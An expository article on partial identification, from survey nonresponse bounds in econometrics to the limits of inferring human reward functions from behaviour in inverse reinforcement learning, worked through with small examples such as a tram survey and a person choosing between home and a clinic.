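# Partial identification as a lasting source of ambiguity about human objectives

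## What does it mean for a question to stay open however much data arrives?

Partial identification is a concept from econometrics, the branch of economics that studies how to draw conclusions from data. A quantity is partially identified when even unlimited data would narrow it only to a set of possible values, all of which fit the data equally well. Most statistical uncertainty shrinks as the sample grows, but uncertainty about a partially identified quantity stops shrinking at some point. Narrowing the answer further requires a different kind of data or an extra assumption.

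Economists developed the idea of partial identification while working on surveys, markets and the effects of policies. Computer scientists ran into the same difficulty in the late 1990s, when they began to infer goals from behaviour. People who want different things may act in exactly the same way, and an observer who sees only their actions then cannot tell what each of them wants, however long they watch.

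### A survey with missing answers

Suppose a city wants to know what share of its adults favour a new tram line. It asks a random sample of them, and 80% answer. Of those who answer, 60% say yes.

Part of the uncertainty about the true share is sampling error, which arises because the people invited may happen to differ from the city as a whole. The conventional 95% margin around the 60% is about 3.4 percentage points either way with 800 answers and about 0.3 points with 80,000. The city can make this error as small as it likes by paying for more interviews.

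More interviews do nothing about the silent fifth. Respondents who said yes make up 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 of the population. If every silent person opposes the tram, the true share is 0.48. If every silent person favours it, the true share is 0.48 + 0.20 = 0.68, and anything in between is possible too. The calculation uses the law of total probability:

P(yes) = P(yes | answers) × P(answers) + P(yes | silent) × P(silent)

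The city can learn three of the four terms on the right as precisely as it wants, but it learns nothing about the fourth, P(yes | silent), which could be any number from 0 to 1. The interval is therefore as wide as the silent share, 0.20. Inviting a million people instead of a thousand doesn't narrow it, because a fifth of them will still be silent.

Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, put both kinds of error on one scale. If a pollster reports the midpoint of the interval after N people have answered, the largest possible mean squared error (the average squared distance between estimate and truth) is

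¼ × [P(answers)² / N + P(silent)²]

Only the first term contains N. For the tram survey, the square root of this quantity is 10.1 percentage points with 800 answers and 10.0 points with 80,000, so collecting a hundred times as many answers reduces it by a tenth of a point.

Real polls can be in a much worse position. Between 28 June and 2 July 2024, the New York Times and Siena College called more than 113,000 American voters and got answers from 1,532, a response rate of about 1.4%. Among respondents who named Donald Trump or Joe Biden, 54.4% preferred Trump, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. Dominitz and Manski calculate that, with no assumptions about the people who did not answer, the estimate is 50.1% plus or minus 49.3 points. (Their margin is one root mean squared error, while the conventional one is nearly two standard errors, so the difference would be even larger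 if both were measured the same way.) We can rule out that almost all the nonrespondents backed the same candidate only by using knowledge about American voters that the poll did not supply.

### Observational equivalence and the identified set

Two hypotheses are *observationally equivalent* when they give the same probability to every observation of the kind available. "All the silent people oppose the tram" and "all the silent people favour it" are equivalent because, under either one, 48% of those invited will say yes, 32% will say no and 20% will say nothing. The city could repeat the survey any number of times without getting evidence for one over the other.

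The *identified set* contains all values of an unknown quantity that are consistent with unlimited data and the stated assumptions. For the tram, it is the interval from 0.48 to 0.68. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, calls it the "sharp identification region", and papers on learning rewards from behaviour often call it the feasible set. If the set has one member, the quantity is *point identified*. If it has several members but rules out some values, the quantity is *partially identified*. If it rules out nothing, the data and assumptions carry no identifying information.

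All three cases occur in the tram survey. Support among people who answer is point identified, support in the whole city is partially identified, and the survey gives no identifying information about support among people who don't answer. As *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) stresses, identification status always depends on the target, the data and the assumptions together, so it makes little sense to call a data set "identified". Usage varies, and *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) applies "partially identified" whenever the data fit more than one value, including when they give no information. Lewbel (2019), in *The Identification Zoo*, found more than two dozen terms for kinds of identification in econometrics alone.

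A partially identified quantity can still settle a practical question. Dufour and Hsiao (2006), in *Identification*, define a function of the unknowns as identifiable if it takes the same value under all observationally equivalent accounts of the data. If the city's rule is to build the tram once 45% of adults support it, the decision is identifiable, because every value from 0.48 to 0.68 leads to building. Under a simple-majority rule, the decision stays open because the range includes values on both sides of 0.5.

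Unlike the middle of a confidence interval, the middle of this interval is not a best guess, because nothing in the data makes 0.58 a likelier value than 0.49. *Bounding MrP* (2026), a paper on estimating local public opinion from surveys, warns that an identified set "has no natural centre". Dominitz and Manski recommend reporting the midpoint because it minimises the largest possible error, not because it is more probable.

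### What an assumption buys

The quickest way to reduce the interval to a single number is to assume that the people who didn't answer resemble those who did. Then 60% of the silent fifth also favour the tram, and the population share is exactly 0.60. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". They usually apply it group by group, assuming for example that silent pensioners resemble pensioners who answered, and then weight the groups to match their true sizes. Manski (2016), in *Credible interval estimates for official statistics with survey nonresponse*, describes this as standard practice in government statistics.

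The extra precision comes entirely from the assumption. No survey result could show the assumption to be false, because only the missing answers could disprove it. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, calls such assumptions non-refutable. The more a researcher assumes, the less believable the conclusion becomes, a trade-off Manski named the Law of Decreasing Credibility. The law gives no way to measure credibility, and two researchers may judge the same assumption differently. But it does rule out treating the 0.60 as a survey finding on the same footing as the interval.

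An assumption can be too weak to yield a single estimate and still narrow the range of possible answers. Assuming that between 40% and 80% of non-respondents favour the tram gives an interval from 0.56 to 0.64, which is enough to establish a majority. For the Times poll, Dominitz and Manski show that assuming Trump's support among non-respondents lay between 30% and 70% cuts the margin from 49.3 points to 19.7. A different assumption, that supporters of the trailing candidate answer less often, so that Trump's support was up to ten points lower among non-respondents than among respondents, cuts the margin to 5.1. It also puts the midpoint for Trump at 49.5%, compared with the conventional estimate of 54.4%, so which candidate appears to lead depends on what is assumed about non-respondents.

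Data can at least refute some assumptions. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) gives the example of patients treated by three clinicians. The data for each clinician separately place the probability of survival between 0.4 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.6, and between 0.5 and 1. Assuming the underlying probability is the same for all three groups, it must lie in all three intervals, so between 0.5 and 0.6. If the intervals had not overlapped, the assumption would have been false. Combining intervals in this way can shrink an identified set a good deal, but how much depends on where the intervals lie as well as how narrow they are. In this example the narrowest interval, from 0.4 to 0.7, contributes nothing because the other two already limit the probability to between 0.5 and 0.6.

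Critics have long complained that honest bounds are too wide to use. The statistician William Cochran helped propose worst-case calculations for surveys in the 1950s and later played them down for this reason. The complaint has some merit when the response rate is as low as 1.4%, but the bounds are not always wide. *Bounding MrP* finds narrow bounds on local opinion both for Swiss referendums and for same-sex marriage in the United States.

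Another response is to choose among the equivalent hypotheses by a rule such as Occam's razor, which favours the simplest. Manski objects that "simplicity" has no agreed meaning, and that he knows of no serious reason to think simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. He adds that a person with a decision to make need not accept one hypothesis and reject the rest. This last point seems the strongest, because even if simplicity were well defined, a city would still need a reason to base its spending on the simplest account of the silent voters.

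### From supply and demand to Manski's programme

Econometricians worked out the distinction between sampling error and identification in the 1940s and 1950s while studying simultaneous-equation models, in which several relations hold at once and jointly produce the recorded figures. The first example in Koopmans's 1949 article is a market for a single good, where the crossing point of a demand line and a supply line fixes the price and the quantity sold. A statistician sees only the crossing points. If both lines shift from week to week for reasons nobody records, the points form a cloud that many different pairs of slopes could have produced. Ten thousand weeks of records can't show which pair is correct any more than fifty can. To recover the demand line, the statistician has to make a further assumption, such as that rainfall shifts supply but not demand.

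Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, separated inference into two steps. The first goes from the observations to the probability distribution that produced them, and more data help with it. The second goes from that distribution to the economic quantities behind it, and he called the difficulty of this step the identification problem. Koopmans and Reiersol (1950), in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*, warned researchers to resist the temptation to choose a model because it makes the quantity they care about identifiable. Molinari quotes this warning at the start of her survey.

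For most of the twentieth century, researchers treated identification as all or nothing and looked for assumptions strong enough to achieve it. An early exception was Ragnar Frisch, who in 1934 published bounds on the slope of a regression line when the explanatory variable contains measurement error. Others followed in scattered fields. Ho and Rosen's *Partial Identification in Applied Research* (2015) dates the beginning of a unified literature to two papers by Charles Manski, from 1989 and 1990. Manski reversed the usual order of work by first asking what the data show with almost no assumptions, then adding assumptions one at a time and reporting how much each one narrowed the set of possible values. The name "partial identification" came into common use only in the early 2000s.

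Some later work inferred motives from conduct. Ho and Rosen describe a study by Federico Ciliberto and Elie Tamer of which airlines serve which city pairs. Ciliberto and Tamer assumed that an airline flies a route exactly when doing so is profitable, given which rivals fly it. On a route with few passengers, either of two airlines might make money alone while both would lose money together. "Only A flies" and "only B flies" are then both stable outcomes, and economic theory does not settle which will happen. Earlier researchers had added a rule for choosing between the two. Ciliberto and Tamer left the rule out and accepted bounds on the airlines' payoffs instead of exact figures.

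### Risk and ambiguity

If we pick at random one of the people who answered the tram survey, the chance that this person favours the tram is 60%. Decision theorists call this *risk*, because the outcome is uncertain but its probability is known. If we instead pick someone who didn't answer, the chance could be anything from 0 to 100%. This is *ambiguity*, and the reasoner represents it with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one.

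This sense of "ambiguity" goes back to the economist Daniel Ellsberg, who in 1961 used the word for situations in which a person can list the possible states of the world but does not assign them probabilities. That amounts to allowing every probability distribution over the list. Manski connected this idea to identification in a 2000 paper, which concluded that "identification problems generate ambiguity in decision making". The identified set is the list of possible states, and the data give no basis for assigning probabilities to its members.

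A Bayesian, who expresses all uncertainty as probabilities, would put a single distribution over the possible views of the people who did not answer the survey and treat the problem as one of risk. The survey does not determine the shape of that distribution inside the identified set, so the reasoner must choose it. Someone unwilling to commit to a single distribution can still act sensibly, for example by choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. Partial identification does not by itself compel ambiguity, because a reasoner can adopt a single set of probabilities without support from the data, but people disagree about whether to do so.

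### Choices over time

Researchers often have to infer what people want from their actions rather than from survey answers, and one day's actions change the situation people face the next. They usually describe such sequences of choices with a *Markov decision process*, a model made up of states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor.

Suppose Maria comes home in the evening to a sink full of dishes. The states are "sink full" and "sink clean", and her actions are to wash up or to leave it. The transition probabilities give the chance of each state next morning after each action. Nobody else washes up, so the sink will be clean if she washes and full if she does not. The *reward function* assigns a number to how much she likes or dislikes what happens. For example, washing up might be worth −2, breakfast in a clean kitchen +3, and everything else 0. The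 *discount factor*, written γ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that she puts on reward one step later. A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state, such as "when the sink is full, always wash up".

Suppose only tonight and tomorrow morning count. With γ at 0.9, washing up is worth −2 + 0.9 × 3 = 0.7 to Maria, and leaving the dishes is worth 0, so a perfect planner washes up. With γ at 0.5, washing up is worth −0.5, so a perfect planner with the same likes and dislikes leaves the dishes.

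Real people are less regular than that. A common model calls a person *Boltzmann-rational* if they choose each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so that better actions are likelier but not certain. With γ at 0.9, the two exponentials are e^0.7, about 2.01, and e^0, which is 1, so Maria washes up on about 67% of such evenings. (Many papers first multiply the values by a constant, and a large constant then describes an almost faultless chooser.)

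Economists know the same formula as the logit model of choice. In *The ET Interview* (Tamer, 2018), Manski recalls that everyone recognised from the beginning that the error assumption behind it was "purely for computational convenience". The Law of Decreasing Credibility applies here too. If an observer assumes only that Maria does the better thing more often than not, the observer can conclude from her 67% that she prefers washing up to leaving the dishes, all things considered. With the exponential formula, the observer can also calculate that the difference in value is 0.7, but that extra detail comes from the formula.

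*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers rewards from behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) models the data source as a function that takes a reward function and returns what an observer would see with unlimited data, such as a policy. If two reward functions produce the same output, no learner can distinguish them using that data alone.

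Many other reward functions would produce the same behaviour as Maria's. A neighbour, Ana, might have the same γ of 0.9 but mind washing up less (−1.1) and care less about a clean kitchen (+2). Washing up is then worth −1.1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.7 to her as well, and she too does it on 67% of evenings. An observer who knows γ and the exponential formula could watch both women for the rest of their lives and learn that washing up is worth 0.7 to each of them, but not how much each dislikes the chore or enjoys the result. Someone deciding whether to give one of them a dishwasher would need to know this.

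An observer might learn more in a richer setting than a two-action kitchen. But Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, report that several reward functions often fit the data equally well even in the limit of infinite data. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace this observation to Stuart Russell in 1998 and also give conditions under which an observer can recover the reward up to a constant. So whether the question stays open depends on what the observer sees and is willing to assume. For humans, the question is whether their behaviour is consistent with only one objective and, if not, why.

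## What do a competent person's choices reveal about their rewards?

Even when a person plans well and has no hidden biases, an observer cannot recover the person's reward function from their choices, because a whole family of reward functions would produce the same choices. This is true even if the observer knows how each action changes the person's situation, what discount factor the person uses, and exactly how likely the person is to take each action in each state.

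Most of what follows uses one small example. Tomas is always either at home or at a clinic, and each day he either stays or goes to the other place. Every action at home gives him a reward of 0, every action at the clinic gives him a reward of 1, and his discount factor γ is 0.9.

### A person who never errs

If Tomas plans perfectly, he goes to the clinic and stays there. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) worked out which rewards fit behaviour of this kind. In the simplest case, rewards depend only on the state. Today's reward is then the same whatever the person does today, so it drops out of the comparison between actions, and only the value of where each action leads matters. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a robotics lecture, derives the condition that must hold in every state s for every alternative action a:

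Σ P(s′ | s, chosen action) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The sums run over the possible next states s′, and V(s′) is the total discounted reward the person collects from s′ on by following their policy.

Let x be the reward at home and y the reward at the clinic. Staying at the clinic forever is worth y + 0.9y + 0.81y + …, which comes to 10y. Starting from home and going straight to the clinic is worth x + 9y. The condition requires that being at the clinic be worth at least as much as being at home, so 10y ≥ x + 9y, which simplifies to y ≥ x. The observer learns that the reward at the clinic is at least as high as the reward at home, but not how much higher. Rewards of 0 and 1 fit, as do 0 and 1,000, and even 0 and 0, because Tomas's choices are then as good as any others.

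Ng and Russell therefore added a rule for choosing among the rewards that pass the test. According to slides from Brown University (2024), the rule selects the reward that makes the chosen actions beat the alternatives by the widest total margin. It also caps the size of rewards, since otherwise doubling every reward would always widen the margin, and it can include a penalty that favours rewards of zero in most states. Methods built on this idea are called maximum-margin methods.

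If we cap Tomas's rewards between −1 and 1 and set a light penalty, the rule returns −1 for home and 1 for the clinic. With a heavy penalty, it returns 0 for both. His actual rewards are 0 for home and 1 for the clinic. The rule produces a single answer, but the cap and penalty determine which one, and nothing Tomas does could show that they were badly chosen.

### Counting unknowns

A person who sometimes errs tells the observer more. Write Q(s,a) for the value of taking action a in state s, which is the reward now plus the discounted value of what follows. For Tomas at home, going to the clinic is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Staying home today and going tomorrow is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. If he is Boltzmann-rational, he goes on e^0.9 / (1 + e^0.9), or about 71%, of the days he wakes up at home. The observer can run the calculation backwards with a formula from economics:

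log [π(a | s) / π(a′ | s)] = Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′)

Here π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. A rate of 71% gives a gap of 0.9 between going and staying. (The formula assumes that the constant multiplying the values is 1. van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, note that the size of the rewards and the amount of noise cannot be told apart, so researchers fix one of them by convention.)

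The formula gives the differences between the values of actions in the same state, but not the values themselves. With S states and A actions, there are S × A rewards to find. The A choice probabilities in each state add up to 1, so only A − 1 of them are free. The observer therefore has S × (A − 1) numbers, which is one too few for each state. Tomas, for example, has four rewards, but his behaviour gives only two free probabilities.

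The shortfall would be larger if the observer did not know Tomas's discount factor or his beliefs about where each action leads. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, include both among the unknowns that a researcher must determine before identifying the rewards.

### The family of rewards behind one policy

The missing number for each state has a precise form. Take any function h that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward to

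r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[h(s′)] − h(s)

where E[h(s′)] is the average of h over the states that the action might lead to. This change is *potential shaping*, and h is the potential. It never alters behaviour, whichever h we pick.

To see why, start from the equation that defines the value of an action:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)]

V(s′) is the value of being in state s′. Researchers use two versions of it. The first is the largest Q available in s′, as if the person will choose perfectly from tomorrow on. The second, the *maximum-entropy* version, adds a bonus for keeping choices varied, and V is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the Q values in s′. Tomas goes to the clinic on 71% of days under both. In both versions, lowering every Q in a state by the same amount lowers V in that state by that amount.

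Now put r_h in place of r, and guess that the new action values are Q(s,a) − h(s). The value of being in s′ then falls by h(s′), and the right-hand side of the equation becomes

r(s,a) + γE[h(s′)] − h(s) + γE[V(s′) − h(s′)] = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] − h(s) = Q(s,a) − h(s)

The terms containing h(s′) cancel and the guess satisfies the equation. Because γ is below 1, the equation has only one solution, so these are the true action values under r_h. Every action in state s has lost the same amount, h(s), which leaves the best action, the gaps between action values, and the choice probabilities of a Boltzmann-rational person unchanged. A lifetime total also changes by the same amount whatever the person does, because each later h is added once and subtracted once, leaving only the h of the starting state.

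Maria and Ana, the two neighbours with the dishes, are an example of this. Maria's rewards are −2 for washing up and 3 for a clean kitchen. If h is 1 for a clean sink and 0 otherwise, the reward for washing up becomes −2 + 0.9 × 1 = −1.1 and the reward for a clean kitchen becomes 3 − 1 = 2, which are Ana's rewards.

For a noisy chooser, potential shaping is also the only source of ambiguity in this setting. In the maximum-entropy version, the logarithm of the probability of an action equals Q(s,a) − V(s), so

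log π(a | s) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s)

The right-hand side is the reward r shaped with h = V. If two different rewards lead to the same policy, both can be shaped into the same function, log π, so each is a shaped version of the other.

The equation also means that the logarithm of the policy is one of the rewards that fit. An observer who has recorded how often a person takes each action can always claim that the person likes each action to the extent that they take it, and the claim will fit the data perfectly. This works because the probabilities in each state add up to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. Under this reward, every state is therefore worth exactly 0, the future drops out of the calculation, and the person takes each action with its recorded probability. Van der Laan and colleagues use this function as a stand-in for the true reward when they compare policies in an unchanged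 environment, where every shaped reward gives the same differences between policies.

### The blocked door

Tomas's true reward, which we call the *place reward*, is 0 for anything he does at home and 1 for anything he does at the clinic. After shaping with h(home) = 0 and h(clinic) = 10, the reward is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 for going to the clinic, 0 for staying at home, 1 + 9 − 10 = 0 for staying at the clinic, and 1 + 0 − 10 = −9 for leaving it. We call this the *trip reward* because all the gains and losses now come from travelling.

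Under the place reward, Tomas gets 1 for each day at the clinic, so a lifetime there is worth 10 to him. Under the trip reward, he gets that 10 discounted by a day, which is 9, for making the journey. He then gets nothing for staying and loses 9 if he leaves. At home, going is worth 9 and staying is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. At the clinic, staying is worth 0 and leaving is worth −9 + 0.9 × 9 = −0.9. In both places, the better choice is ahead by 0.9, as it was under the place reward.

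Then somebody blocks the clinic door, so anyone who sets out from home ends the day at home. Under the place reward, trying no longer changes what Tomas earns, so he is indifferent between trying and not trying. Under the trip reward, he still earns 9 for each attempt, so he tries every day. The third row of the table adds the *habit reward*, which is the logarithm of his policy.

| | Going to the clinic | Staying home | Staying at the clinic | Leaving the clinic | Goes to the clinic, door open | Tries to go, door blocked |
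|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 71% | 50% |
| Trip reward | 9 | 0 | 0 | −9 | 71% | over 99.9% |
| Habit reward | −0.34 | −1.24 | −0.34 | −1.24 | 71% | 71% |

No record of what Tomas did while the door was open could be evidence for one row over another. The three rewards also describe different people, one who likes being at the clinic, one who likes getting there, and one who just does what he usually does. The next section covers whether watching him in a second environment would settle the question.

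### Who worked this out

Economists and computer scientists reached the result from different directions. The economists wanted to explain choices that unfold over time, such as when to replace bus engines, which John Rust modeled in 1987. They assumed that people choose perfectly but have passing moods or private reasons the researcher does not see. If those unseen shocks follow a particular bell-like distribution, choices follow the exponential formula. Rawat and Rust credit Hotz and Miller (1993) and Rust (1994) with early proofs that choice probabilities do not determine preferences unless the researcher adds restrictions.

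Programmers often add bonus rewards to help a learning program find a good policy sooner, but some bonuses lead it to a bad one. If a program in Tomas's position earned an extra 9 for each trip to the clinic and had no penalty for leaving, its best policy would be to shuttle back and forth. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell studied this problem in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). They proved that a bonus equal to the discounted difference in a potential between two states never changes which policies are optimal. Any other bonus can change them in some environment, so a programmer who knows nothing more about the environment cannot rely on it. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number also leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known failures to bonuses of the wrong form.

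Programmers valued the guarantee that a potential-shaping bonus never changes behaviour, but it also means that nobody can detect the bonus from behaviour. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002, within the economists' model, that such bonuses are the only part of the reward an observer can't detect once the transition probabilities and the discount factor are known. Cao and colleagues gave the corresponding result for the maximum-entropy model in 2021. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it from finite sets of states and actions to much more general ones, including continuous ones. In that setting, behaviour determines the reward except for potential shaping and any changes in situations that the person has no chance of reaching.

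The economists' model attributes a person's irregular choices to unseen moods, while the maximum-entropy model attributes them to a taste for variety. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two models predict exactly the same behaviour once their scales match. So Tomas's behaviour doesn't show whether he stays home on 29% of mornings because he feels tired on those mornings or because he likes a change.

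### How researchers end up with one reward

Magnac and Thesmar also showed that the rewards have a single solution if the researcher knows the reward for one action in every state. Economists call this the anchor action. In the bus model, the anchor is replacing the engine, because the researcher can specify the cost of a new engine in advance. The choice probabilities leave one number per state undetermined, so one known reward per state is exactly enough to determine the rest.

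Kang calls the anchor "a *normalization*, not a restriction", since some reward with the required anchor fits any behaviour. Rawat and Rust say that the assumption is "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor gives wrong rewards, and possibly wrong predictions, while the model still fits perfectly. Both are right, but Tomas's case shows why Rawat and Rust's warning matters more in practice. An economist might reasonably assume that staying put has a reward of 0, both at home and at the clinic. This requires h(home) = 0 and h(clinic) = 10, the same potentials that turned the place reward into the trip reward. The economist therefore predicts that Tomas will push at a blocked door forever, and the perfect fit doesn't reveal the error. In the terms of the tram survey, the anchor is a non-refutable assumption.

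The economist could have worked out how much the rewards differ by assuming that they depend only on where Tomas is. Staying and going must then have the same reward at each place, which forces h(home) and h(clinic) to be equal. The rewards can now vary only by a constant added to all of them, so the clinic's reward must be exactly 1 higher than home's. This doesn't work in every environment, because actions must move people between states in sufficiently varied ways. The economist would also be assuming, without verifying it, that Tomas doesn't care about the journey.

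Machine-learning researchers have tried to separate reward from potential using the data. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Justin Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains a classifier to tell an expert's moves from those of an imitating program, while the imitator learns to fool it. The classifier's score has two parts, one meant to capture the reward and the other the potential. Kang shows that when training reaches its exact end point and each action has only one possible outcome, the score equals the logarithm of the expert's policy, which an observer could have calculated from the choice frequencies. Recovering the reward from that score requires four conditions: rewards depend only on the state, each action has only one possible outcome, the states are suitably connected and covered by the data, and training has reached its exact end point. If any of these fails,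 the reward remains ambiguous.

Maximum-entropy methods select a single pattern of behaviour, or policy, but not a single reward. Among all the policies that match certain recorded facts about a person, such as how much time they spend at the clinic, these methods pick the most random one. Many rewards remain possible because, as van der Laan and colleagues point out, every shaped version of the reward gives the data the same likelihood. A single reward comes out only if the researcher has narrowed the options beforehand, for instance by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of a few listed features. The reported weights then depend partly on which features were listed.

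### What other kinds of data leave open

Skalse and colleagues extended this analysis from choices to other kinds of evidence. They define the ambiguity of a data source as the set of changes to the reward that would leave the data unchanged. In the table, comparisons are "noisy" if the person picks the better of two trajectories (sequences of states and actions) with the probability given by the exponential formula, and "error-free" if they always pick the better one.

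| What the observer has, in unlimited quantity | What stays open about the reward |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| The choice probabilities of a Boltzmann-rational person | Potential shaping with any h; moving reward between possible next states |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories from a starting state | Potential shaping with the same h in every starting state; rewards for steps nobody can reach |
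| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Rewards for impossible steps |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | Rewards for impossible steps; the overall scale, and in some environments any change that keeps single-step rewards in order and zero at zero |
| Error-free comparisons of whole trajectories from a starting state | At least potential shaping with the same h in every starting state, the overall scale, and rewards for unreachable steps |
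| Choices between gambles over whole trajectories | The same three things, and nothing else |

Comparisons of fragments are informative because they cut the future off. Ask Tomas to compare one day of staying at home with one day of staying at the clinic. Under the place reward these pay 0 and 1, so he picks the clinic about 73% of the time. Under the trip reward both pay 0 and he picks each half the time. Comparisons of whole lives starting from home would never separate the two, because the totals are identical. (This takes for granted that a person can judge a day at the clinic without thinking about what it leads to.)

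Noisy comparisons can reveal more about a person's rewards than error-free ones, which show only which option is better. If the person's errors follow the exponential formula, they err more often when the options are close, so the frequency of errors also shows how much better one option is. Skalse and colleagues caution that this advantage depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having unlimited data. With many other kinds of noise, the frequencies would not carry the same information about the size of the difference.

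A person's observed behaviour leaves more ambiguity about their rewards than their full policy would. A perfect planner visits only some states. If Tomas never went to a hospital across town, his behaviour would show only that its rewards weren't good enough to draw him there. A Boltzmann-rational person eventually tries every action, so an observer misses only unreachable states.

The ambiguity also carries over to anything computed from the data. If two rewards lead to the same policy, any statistic or estimate derived from that policy is the same for both, so a better algorithm can't tell them apart. Combining sources whose ambiguities differ can help, but most of the sources in the table are ambiguous in similar ways as long as the environment stays the same.

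### Rewards that depend on where an action leads

So far each reward has depended only on a state and an action. Suppose it can also depend on the next state, so that trying to reach the clinic may have one reward if Tomas gets in and another if he doesn't. This changes what we can infer from the blocked door.

In this form, potential shaping adds γh(s′) − h(s), where s′ is the state that actually follows, not an average. The trip reward is then 9 for arriving at the clinic and 0 for setting out and ending up at home. When someone blocks the door, Tomas gets no reward for trying, so the trip reward predicts indifference, as the place reward does. Potential shaping in this form preserves optimal behaviour in every environment, provided the discount factor stays the same.

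But there is now a second kind of ambiguity, which Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution. Choices depend on an action's average reward over its possible outcomes, so an observer can't tell how the reward divides among those outcomes. Suppose the bus to the clinic arrives 80% of the time and turns back 20% of the time. A person who gains 1 from arriving and loses 4 when the bus turns back gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0 on average. Someone who cares about neither outcome also gets 0, so the two behave identically.

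If an outcome never happens, its reward has no effect on behaviour and can be anything. While the clinic door works, Tomas never ends the day at home after setting out, so his reward for that outcome could be 0, 100 or −100. Once the door is blocked, what he does depends on that unknown reward. More generally, Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the transition probabilities differ between the old and new environments, the data from the old one are consistent with any average reward in the new one.

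The result depends on letting rewards vary with the next state. Without that, S′-redistribution disappears, but potential shaping again leads to different predictions in new environments. So the blocked door case remains unresolved whichever way the researcher writes the reward.

### People whose patience changes

All of this assumes that people discount the future exponentially, giving weight γ to tomorrow's reward, γ² to the next day's, and so on. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) points to extensive evidence that hyperbolic discounting describes humans better. Hyperbolic discounting gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + kt), where k is positive, so the weight falls steeply at first and then more slowly.

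Someone who discounts like this can change their mind without learning anything new. In Skalse and Abate's example, with k = 1, the rewards are −1 for buying a gym membership, −16 for exercising and 30 for enjoying the benefits. Before buying, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, more than the 0 for going home. After buying, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals.

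The observer therefore has to decide what it means for this person to plan well. Skalse and Abate define three types. A *resolute* person sticks to the original plan, buying the membership and exercising. A *naïve* person buys it and then goes home. A *sophisticated* person foresees the change of heart and never buys. For noisy versions of the naïve and sophisticated types, the observer can recover the reward up to a counterpart of potential shaping. This transformation again subtracts an arbitrary number from all the action values in each state. The exact ambiguity for the resolute type is still unknown.

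The ambiguity is more troubling if the observer wants to know what the person would choose with steady, exponential discounting, perhaps because the reversals look like a weakness the person would rather not have. Skalse and Abate show that in nearly every environment with a fixed maximum length, for each reward there is another that produces exactly the same behaviour but a different best policy under exponential discounting. The only exception is when the exponential discount factor γ equals the weight the person puts on the next step relative to now, which is one half for the gym-goer.

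Tomas's case shows how a change of discount factor can do this. If we shape his place reward with h(clinic) = −10 instead of 10, going to the clinic gives a reward of −9, staying at home 0, staying at the clinic 2 and leaving it 11. With γ at 0.9, he behaves exactly as before. If an adviser plans on his behalf with γ at 0.5, the best plan under the place reward is still to go to the clinic and stay, but under the new reward it is to stay at home, and to leave the clinic at once if he is already there. The adviser could not tell which plan to recommend even with perfect knowledge of Tomas's behaviour.

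## Does watching people in more environments settle the matter?

Watching a competent person in a second environment can remove nearly all the ambiguity left by the first. Rewards that lead to the same choices in one environment often lead to different choices in another, so each new environment can rule some of them out. Several theorems give conditions under which only trivial differences remain. They assume that the person's rewards stay the same across environments, and that the observer knows how each environment works and how noisy the person's choices are.

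### Ambiguity that no experiment could remove

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) divides the ambiguity about rewards into two kinds. *Representational* ambiguity comes from the choice of scale and zero point. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same optimal behaviour in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because subtracting 1 from each reward in the first list and dividing by 3 gives the second. *Experimental* ambiguity arises when the observer has not yet tried an environment in which two candidate rewards lead to different choices.

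Amin and Singh studied perfect planners whose rewards depend only on the state. They proved that two such rewards lead to the same behaviour in every environment only if they differ by a scale factor and an added constant. The one exception is indifference, which no experiment can rule out because a person who is indifferent to everything may act in any way.

An experimenter who could set up any environment would need few of them. The experimenter first pairs up the states and lets the person either stay where they are or move to the partner state. The choice shows which of the two has the higher reward, whatever the person's discount factor. Each round halves the number of candidates for the best state, and the same procedure finds the worst. Then, in each remaining state, the person chooses between staying there for good and taking a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with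 probability α and to the best state otherwise. By adjusting α until the person is indifferent, the experimenter finds where the state's reward lies between the worst and the best. With 100 states and a precision of one thousandth of the range, this takes about 24 environments, with 7 to find the best state, 7 to find the worst, and 10 to adjust α.

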